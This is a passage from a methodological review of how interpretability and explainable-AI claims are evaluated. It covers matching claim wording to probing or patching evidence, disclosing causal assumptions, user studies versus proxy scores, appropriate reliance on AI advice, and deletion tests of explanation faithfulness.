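If the claim is on a higher rung than the evidence, the researcher can run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. The following examples, based on cases that Joshi and colleagues discuss, show both options.

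Suppose a researcher writes that "the model encodes sentiment in layer 12," and the evidence is a linear probe that labels 92% of held-out texts correctly as positive or negative. This evidence supports the narrower claim that "a linear probe can predict sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on held-out text." Many different probes could reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activations, and the model may use none of those directions. To keep the original claim, the researcher would need to alter the part of the activations that carries sentiment and show that the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

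A researcher might claim, "This attention head is the mechanism that picks the name." An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. To test the claim, the researcher runs the model on prompts such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" and replaces the head's activation with the one from the same prompt with the names swapped. This technique is called activation patching. In this example, the output shifts from "Anna" towards "Tom". The evidence supports a narrower claim, "Patching this head changes which name the model picks, on average, over the prompts we tested."

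Calling this head "the mechanism" implies that the model depends on it and that no other component could take its place. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions. The researcher first restores the head's normal activation in a run with a corrupted prompt and checks whether the model gives the right name again. She then disturbs the head in a normal run and checks whether the model stops giving the right name. Even if both tests succeed, another set of components could have the same effect.

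Suppose a researcher deletes the word "Posting" from one message, sees the classifier's atheism score fall, and writes, "The classifier identifies atheist messages by the word 'Posting'." Her evidence is interventional, but it covers only one message, so she should write, "In this message, deleting 'Posting' lowered the atheism score." To support a more general claim, she could delete the word from every test message that contains it and report the average change. She should also check that the result doesn't depend on whether she removes the word or replaces it with another.

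### How often the wording exceeds the method

To see how common such sentences are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims about the insides of models, taken from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They rated each claim twice, once for the rung its method can reach and once for the rung its wording implies. They counted "predicts" and "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third rung. The gap is the number of rungs by which the second rating exceeds the first.

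They excluded one claim that rested on conceptual analysis. Of the other 185 claims, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%).

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

Most one-rung gaps arose when authors described interventions, typically activation patching, with phrases such as "performs" or "the circuit". In two-rung gaps, authors used third-rung wording for purely observational evidence, such as "the model encodes" for a probe's accuracy. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. It averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

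Joshi and colleagues name two papers whose wording fits their methods. One evaluates sparse autoencoders by intervening on their units and says the units "mediate" knowledge. The other studies probes that monitor a deployed system. It reports how well they work and makes no claim about what the model represents.

The main weakness of the pilot is that language models did the rating. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, extracted and rated the claims with human oversight. The team then had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, rate the same claims from written instructions. Agreement was moderate, at 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team had set a minimum of 0.6 for both in advance. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording of only 34% of the claims.

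The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which model did the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims the second time, when it worked from a fixed prompt without the earlier tools and human guidance. The confidence interval of 44% to 63% reflects only the choice of papers, so the true uncertainty is larger. The models also share much of their training data, so they could make the same mistakes. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared.

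The ratings also did not account for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper with gaps was about an algorithm that a network had learned. It made specific predictions, and several groups have replicated its findings.

For authors who want to avoid such gaps, they provide a checklist with seven steps:

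1. State the estimand, such as a probe's accuracy at detecting plural nouns in layer 8.
2. State which rung the method reaches.
3. State which rung the claim requires.
4. If the method's rung is lower, strengthen the method or weaken the claim.
5. List the alternatives that the evidence leaves open, for example that the probe responds to the length of the word.
6. Report what varied in the robustness checks, such as prompt templates or random seeds.
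7. State where the claim stops, for example at one small model and English sentences.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

A method can reach the right rung and still produce results that fit several explanations. To conclude from a patching experiment that a circuit causes a behaviour, a researcher must assume, among other things, that patching did not activate a normally inactive parallel pathway. This kind of condition is called an identification assumption. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state these assumptions openly, as economists do when they claim that a policy had an effect.

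They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods, and rated each on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the coder looked for | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | An explicit causal claim with its basis, one without its basis, an implicit causal claim, or association only | 0 with basis, 2 without, 8 implicit, 0 association only |
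| Assumptions in the main text | A dedicated section, partial discussion, or none | 0 dedicated, 6 partial, 4 none |
| Falsifiability | A test that could show an assumption to be false, a partial check of how sensitive the results are, or neither | 0 tests, 3 partial, 7 neither |
| Substitution of a validation score | Whether the authors treat a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

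The last dimension is the most important for choosing a test. A validation score might measure the size of a patching effect, or how far each unit of a sparse autoencoder seems to have a single meaning. A large patching effect could have travelled through a parallel pathway, so the score cannot test the assumption that there was no such pathway. The two papers that kept scores and assumptions separate were both written to show how such scores can mislead.

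Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so the counts are illustrative and not estimates for the field. Requiring a dedicated section is a demanding standard, since six papers partly discussed their assumptions without one.

Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders and again found no dedicated sections, which they consider their most robust result. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section, so the result adds little to the evidence from the original ten papers. The extended audit is more informative about the substitution of scores, which the coders found in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

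Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors should then number their assumptions, give the evidence for each, test the core ones or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. Authors who make only descriptive claims would be exempt. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these discussions of assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

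### Claims that can turn out wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want to use interpretability to evaluate models, including models whose outputs look fine. They argue that this requires claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if an intervention or other test could show it is wrong. It is reproducible if it holds across repeated runs, small changes, and inputs unlike those the researcher started with. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in a situation nobody has examined yet.

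Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here, and the model used the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the model to write "el" and wants to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men. Suppose that, in the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Then "the neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" describe the neuron's behavior on such sentences equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

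More sentences of the same kind would not show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, but sentences about a female doctor and a male nurse could. If the neuron responds to doctors, it should be active for the female doctor and inactive for the male nurse. If it responds to men, it should do the reverse. A researcher who writes down the claim "this neuron responds to doctors" should therefore also write down both predictions before running those sentences.

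Lee and colleagues find that many current claims fall short. An intervention on a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as an intervention on a different feature. They rate four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps and models built around concepts that experts choose), and none fully meets all three standards. Each rating is a yes, no or maybe for a whole family, which is too coarse to judge a particular study. If a researcher claims only that a probe can read a property, the claim is easy to falsify and the result easy to reproduce by measuring the probe's accuracy on new text. The same probe gives much less support to a claim that the model uses the property.

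### Whether "encodes" is only a convention

Some would object that this reads too much into ordinary vocabulary, because researchers who write that a model encodes tense mean that a probe can predict tense from its activations, and their colleagues understand this.

The objection has some support. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that authors often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". They also use the word inconsistently, since their instructions to raters put "encodes" on the third rung but their checklist for authors treats it as association. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that says the model encodes tense has no gap. When they reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the share of claims with a gap fell from 53.5% to 47%.

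Other authors do use the weak sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, applies the word even to information that the network's later computation never uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar practice with another verb, "represent". If a probe for cats performs very well, researchers say that the units it reads represent the feature "cat". The paper then reports the objection that such correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that the network represents that feature specifically.

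However, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that "encoding" refers to the opposite mapping in neuroscience. An encoding probe predicts the activations from the property, while the decoding probes discussed so far predict the property from the activations. A neuroscientist could therefore take "encodes" to refer to a different experiment.

Researchers may also be unsure what such words require. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described recordings of brain activity to neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and analysed 520 responses. Most respondents believed that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether a brain area or neuron that responded to faces represented them, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed. Their answers clustered around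 the middle, which suggests uncertainty rather than division. They were more willing to say that the area or neuron responded to faces or processed them.

In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) disputes Favela and Machery's conclusion that scientists should reform or abandon the concept, arguing that it depends on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. The survey was also about brains, and researchers who work on language models may agree more closely about their own terms. But the survey is some evidence against assuming that readers share a precise meaning.

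Wording can also affect people who never read the original study. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) examined 300 statements from diabetes guidelines. Of the 114 that made causal claims, 27% expressed stronger causation than any study they cited. About 35% of the recommendations needed stronger causal evidence than the statements around them expressed. Some of these jumps may be legitimate, because several weak studies can together support a stronger conclusion. Still, claims can get stronger as they pass from one document to the next, even when the original wording was cautious.

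An author who wants to use "encodes" in the weak sense can define it in one sentence, for example as "a linear probe predicts the property with at least 90% accuracy on held-out text". A probe is the right test for a claim that uses this definition, but the author must then keep to it. If she later recommends editing layer 12 to change how the model handles sentiment, she is relying on the stronger sense and needs an intervention to support it.

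## Choosing between real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

After writing down a claim, a researcher has to decide who will take part in the test and what they will do. This choice matters most when the claim is that explanations help people make better decisions. She can test that claim with people doing a real or simplified task, or use an automatic score instead of people.

### Cost, control and what each result supports

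Testing an explanation method on a real task takes expert time. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had three professional fraud analysts review 500 online purchases under each of seven conditions. At the analysts' average speeds, this comes to about 61 hours of work. Online participants are much cheaper. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, paid 200 people $2 each to predict an AI's answers and 113 people $5 each to make decisions with its help. An automatic score needs only computing time, and anyone with the same code and data can repeat the measurement.

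Simplified tasks also give the researcher more control. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, so they could decide how often and when in the session it would be wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which their AI was about as accurate as the participants, and randomly assigned around 100 people to each condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few for this kind of random assignment. All three went through the main stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences between conditions.

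If the fraud experiment succeeds, the researcher can say that these analysts, with this model and this screen, lost less money when they saw explanations. A simplified task would let her say that people like her volunteers did that task better with explanations. An automatic score would let her say only that one method scores higher than another. To support a claim about analysts with either the simplified task or the automatic score, she needs evidence that its results predict those of the experiment with analysts.

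Most researchers don't test their explanation methods with people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences over seven years. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) searched much more widely and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a human study.

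The two shares differ partly because Suh and colleagues divided by the number of all papers that used the keywords, including any that made no claim about people. Their search would also miss user studies described in unexpected terms. The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found lies between the two. To measure how often claims and tests don't match, someone would have to count the papers that claim to help people and check how many of them tested that claim.

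### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca and colleagues compared a simplified task with a real one, using the same 24 photographs of meals. Their simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so a person could notice that it had mistaken beets for bacon.

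In the simplified task, 183 people saw the photograph, the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations had examples for half of the session and ingredient lists for the other half.

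| Result | Predicting the AI | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that gave examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that gave examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct answers on the AI's errors, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers on the AI's errors, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. Choosing an explanation by asking users of the finished system which one they liked would therefore have left more errors uncorrected.

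The two tasks agreed better on accuracy. Averaged over all the questions, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy in either task. The only accuracy difference that the simplified task failed to predict was on the questions the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that attention explains the difference between the tasks. A person who has to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas a person judging a meal can skip it. They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The group was small and mostly graduate students, but the result suggests that think-aloud studies, a common way of studying users, may mislead.

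The real task also seemed to show that explanations help. People answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

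### Whether people can predict the model's output

Predicting a model's output is the right task if the claim is that people understand the model. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five explanation methods made two neural networks more simulatable. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

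Such tests are easy to design badly. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who sees the explanation for a test question can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Participants can also succeed by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. The review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so this strategy would usually have worked on ordinary test data. Hase and Bansal selected questions on which the models were right half of the time, so that the strategy would do no better than guessing.

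In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In both tests, the gain from the first round to the second measures the effect of the explanations.

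The 32 students gave 2,166 answers. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data (95% confidence interval ±8.8), but by only 1.0 point on the reviews (±9.6). A method that points to a similar learned example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (±8.6). No other gain was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance, so even the two significant gains need replication.

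An explanation can be correct and still not help someone predict a model's output. In one example, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and a method called Anchor identified the presence of that word as the condition for the rating. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The condition no longer applied, so the explanation gave the students no information about the new rating, which was negative.

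The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the students then answered correctly. For the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings could still be modestly related to accuracy, but a researcher could not use them in place of the test.

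Even a clear success in such a test would not show that people make better decisions. For example, someone may learn to predict that a classifier will call sarcastic reviews positive without being able to tell which reviews are sarcastic.

### Automatic scores and the accuracy of users

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked whether automatic scores for heatmaps predict how well people work with them. They showed 320 lay users photographs with an image classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and asked them whether the label was right. Some users saw nothing else, and others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label.

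The team used two well-known heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. They also included heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. These maps contain no information about the classifier, so they show how much users gain simply from having the object pointed out. The photographs came from ImageNet or a set of 120 dog breeds, and included some that the team had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

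| What users saw besides the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with no explanation. Similar images helped people recognise everyday objects but misled them about dog breeds, perhaps because most lay users cannot tell closely related breeds apart.

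For these averages, the team deliberately over-sampled difficult images and the classifier's mistakes. When they weighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs by how often each type occurs in practice, users with heatmaps scored up to 4 points higher than users with only the confidence. Users shown similar images identified dogs slightly more accurately than the classifier alone (82.9% against 81.1%). Whether explanations appear to help therefore depends on which average a researcher reports, even though the users and their answers are the same.

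Nguyen and colleagues then calculated three common scores for the GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. All three measure whether a heatmap covers the box a person has drawn around the object. The strongest correlation between any score and users' accuracy was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet. For GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

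This is good evidence against using box scores to claim that heatmaps help people, but it doesn't apply to every automatic score. Overlap with a box measures whether the heatmap highlights the area where a person marked the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations across single images, some of which only two people had judged with a given heatmap. An accuracy based on two answers is noisy enough to weaken the correlation even if a real relationship existed. They used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the scores predict how well people catch the classifier's mistakes.

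### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The design of an experiment can change its conclusion, even with real users and a real task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with an online retailer whose model gives every purchase a fraud score. Analysts review the purchases with intermediate scores. Three analysts made decisions with only the purchase details, then with the score as well, and finally with explanations of the score from one of three feature attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

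Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but changed the design. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, the rate in the retailer's actual review queue. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The study also added two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features in the explanations and one with useless features, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

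They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly blocked purchase as costing 0.8 times its value, using estimates they had checked with the analysts. The measure divides the total loss by the revenue the retailer would get if every decision were right.

| What the analysts saw | First study: accuracy | First study: seconds | Second study: accuracy | Second study: revenue lost | Second study: seconds |
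|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Also random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Also irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

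In their abstract, Jesus and colleagues wrote that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy and no reduction in lost revenue. Explanations slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

The two studies disagree less about explanations than this suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that Jesus and colleagues reported a statistically significant gain, but Jesus and colleagues' own tests found no significant difference between the explanations and the score alone. The clearest reversal is in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. One possible reason is that analysts used to seeing about 15% fraud approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent.

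The choice of measure can change which explanation method looks best. In the second study, analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also lost the most revenue, because they blocked fewer legitimate purchases but missed more fraud. The differences between the explanation methods were not statistically significant, but they were large enough to change which method a buyer would choose. Accuracy was also a poor measure of skill, since an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time.

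The explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they referred about the same share of cases to senior colleagues either way. If the study had used only a questionnaire, this confidence would have looked like a benefit.

Neither study can show that explanations never help with fraud. The results come from three people who saw the explanations last, after they had practised with the score. With 500 purchases per condition, chance alone could shift the difference in accuracy between two conditions by almost 5 points either way, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

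### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%. The explanations seemed useful, but the people who had them were still less accurate than the AI alone.

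They therefore tested explanations on tasks where neither the person nor the AI was clearly better. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission test questions, close to people's accuracy when working alone in pilot studies. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

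People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations brought no further improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced it. Explanations written by an expert did no better. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with expert explanations that also covered the alternative answer if the AI was unsure, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence.

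Although the averages were nearly equal, the explanations changed people's behaviour. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those errors without help, which may have taught them to be careful.

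Suppose a question has two possible answers, so that rejecting wrong advice always produces the right one. The accuracy of the person and the AI together is then

A = a · r + (1 − a) · s

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its correct advice that people follow, and s is the share of its wrong advice that they reject. Say the AI is right 84% of the time. Without explanations, people follow 95% of its correct advice and reject 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 98% and reject 34%. Their overall accuracy is 87.8% in both cases. If the AI's accuracy later falls to 60%, people without explanations will be right 77% of the time and people with them only 72%.

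Appropriate reliance means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. To test for it, researchers have to report separately how often people do each, and the test must include enough of the AI's mistakes to estimate how often people reject wrong advice. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 questions each person answered. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer, so researchers should also report accuracy after rejection.

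The same problem arises with language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models and expressions of uncertainty reduced it. Either effect can be good or bad, depending on whether the answers were right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a model can present invented content in the same fluent, confident language as facts, which makes errors hard to notice. A model's explanation of its own answer can have the same fault.

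*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how likely a person is to rely on a wrong but confident answer. Participants relied on about 65% of answers that the model had phrased with certainty. Multiplying reliance by each model's rate of overconfidence gave an estimate of nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. This calculation assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong, but anyone who recognises an error will not rely on that answer. The experiment varied wording rather than explanations, so it shows a risk that tests of explanations should control for.

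A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measurements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with language models that separately records how often participants use the AI's predictions and how much they say they rely on the AI. The link between the two is a hypothesis to test in the experiment.

### Calculating how much an explanation could help

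An explanation can fail to improve decisions because it is bad, because people ignore it, or because the task leaves nothing to improve. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose calculating the room for improvement before running the main experiment. This requires specifying the possible decisions, the facts that determine which one is right, and the value of each outcome.

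Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one is worth 0.5 either way. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to do no biopsies, worth 0.5 per patient. Now suppose the X-rays and records divide the patients into two equal groups, with the disease present in 70% of one and 10% of the other. An ideal doctor would do biopsies only in the first group, for an average value of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 per patient. Better use of the information can therefore add at most 0.1 per patient, which they call the theoretic value of explanation.

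Real doctors already use some of this information. Suppose they order biopsies for half of the patients, and the disease is present in 66% of those patients and 14% of the others. Their decisions are worth 0.58, so an explanation could add at most 0.02 by helping them use the X-rays and records better. Guo and colleagues call this maximum gain the human-complementary value. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot study in which people work without explanations. The final quantity, the behavioural value, is the actual difference in results between people with and without explanations, preferably measured in a randomised experiment.

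On real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best policy without information achieves. They obtained the doctors' decisions by applying rules to written radiology reports, so the example shows how the method works but is not a study of doctors using explanations.

A method such as LIME computes its explanation from the input and the model, so a perfectly rational person who already had the input and the output, and knew how they related to the disease, would gain nothing from it. Anyone who expects an explanation to help must therefore assume that people do not fully use the information they have. This is reasonable, but it means that the theoretic value depends on the task and not on the explanation. Some explanation might help if the value is high, but the researcher should find another task if it is low.

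Guo and colleagues applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews. People's own decisions already captured most of the information in the explanations, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people judged poorly on their own and had much room to improve. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so a large part of the heatmaps' gain may not depend on which words they highlight.

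Guo and colleagues say their calculation would have predicted the disappointing result on beer and book reviews. They did the calculation after the result was known, and it is not quite a prediction. An explanation that contains no new information can still help by drawing attention to something the reader missed in the text, and they estimate that this accounts for most of the potential benefit in the hotel study.

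The estimates are also hard to make for text and images. Every photograph is different, so a calculation that treats each one separately would let the ideal person memorise the right answers and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on new data, but the result then depends on the grouping. In another demonstration, on detecting harmful training data with sparse autoencoders, they used a language model instead of human participants. The calculated limits may still be useful, but the behavioural value describes that language model's decisions rather than people's.

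### When a proxy is enough

Despite these results, there is a good case for proxies. User studies are noisy as well as expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between people. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, σ was about 8 points for users who saw no explanation. With around 30 people per group, as they had, a study would reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. Detecting 3 points would take about 120 people per group, and a comparison of ten methods would need 1,200. A researcher can calculate an automatic score for all ten on thousands of images in an afternoon, and a rival team can check the result.

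A precise score does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A proxy is enough by itself only for a claim about the proxy. A claim about people also needs the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for, which means showing that better proxy scores go with better results for similar users, on a similar task and with the same kind of explanation. The task must be similar because, in the dog and ImageNet results, the same explanation helped on one set of photographs and did harm on the other.

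To check a proxy, a researcher could take several methods with very different proxy scores, run a user study of each, and see whether the scores and the studies rank the methods in the same order. With three methods, the rankings will match by chance one time in six, but with five they will match only one time in 120. The study should measure the result the claim is about, such as revenue lost to fraud. It should also include a placebo explanation, because a score that ranks a placebo above methods that help people is useless as a proxy for that result.

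Until someone has done this, researchers can still use proxies to decide which methods deserve a user study. Nguyen and colleagues used a small pilot in a similar way, dropping three heatmap methods because their maps were too noisy to be useful. But a bad filter could remove the best method before anyone tries it. If Nguyen and colleagues had kept only explanations that could be scored against a bounding box, they would have excluded similar training images, which helped people most on ImageNet.

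## Testing whether an explanation shows what the output depended on

The box scores that Nguyen and colleagues calculated measure how well a heatmap agrees with a mark a person made on the image. Some researchers use similar comparisons as evidence that a heatmap shows what the model's output depended on. Such scores cannot support this claim, because the person marked the image without examining the model.

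### Agreement with human judgement

Suppose annotators mark the words that show a newsgroup message is about atheism. In one message they choose "God", "belief" and "evidence". LIME highlights "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so its overlap with the annotation is zero.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such annotations, partly because people need explanations of wrong outputs too. When the classifier mislabels a message, the annotators have marked the reasons for the correct label, which the classifier did not give.

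An overlap of zero could mean that LIME misdescribed the classifier, or that it correctly described a bad one. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the blame problem and argues that it affects almost every common way of evaluating explanations of single outputs. To tell which is true, a researcher needs evidence about the model that comes from neither the annotators nor the explanation. She can get it by changing the input, the training data or the model.

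### Deleting inputs in order of importance

In a deletion test, the researcher removes the parts of an input in order of importance score, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation is right, the output should fall quickly.

To see how this works, imagine a classifier simple enough to write down. Its atheism score is

0.10 + 0.40·Posting + 0.20·Host + 0.10·Re + 0.08·evidence + 0.02·God

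where each word counts as 1 if it is in the message and 0 if the researcher has deleted it. A message with all five words scores 0.90. Explanation A ranks the words by their true weights. Explanation B ranks them as a person might, with "evidence" first, then "God", "Re", "Host" and "Posting".

| Words deleted | Explanation A | Explanation B | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
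| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of the five deletions | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

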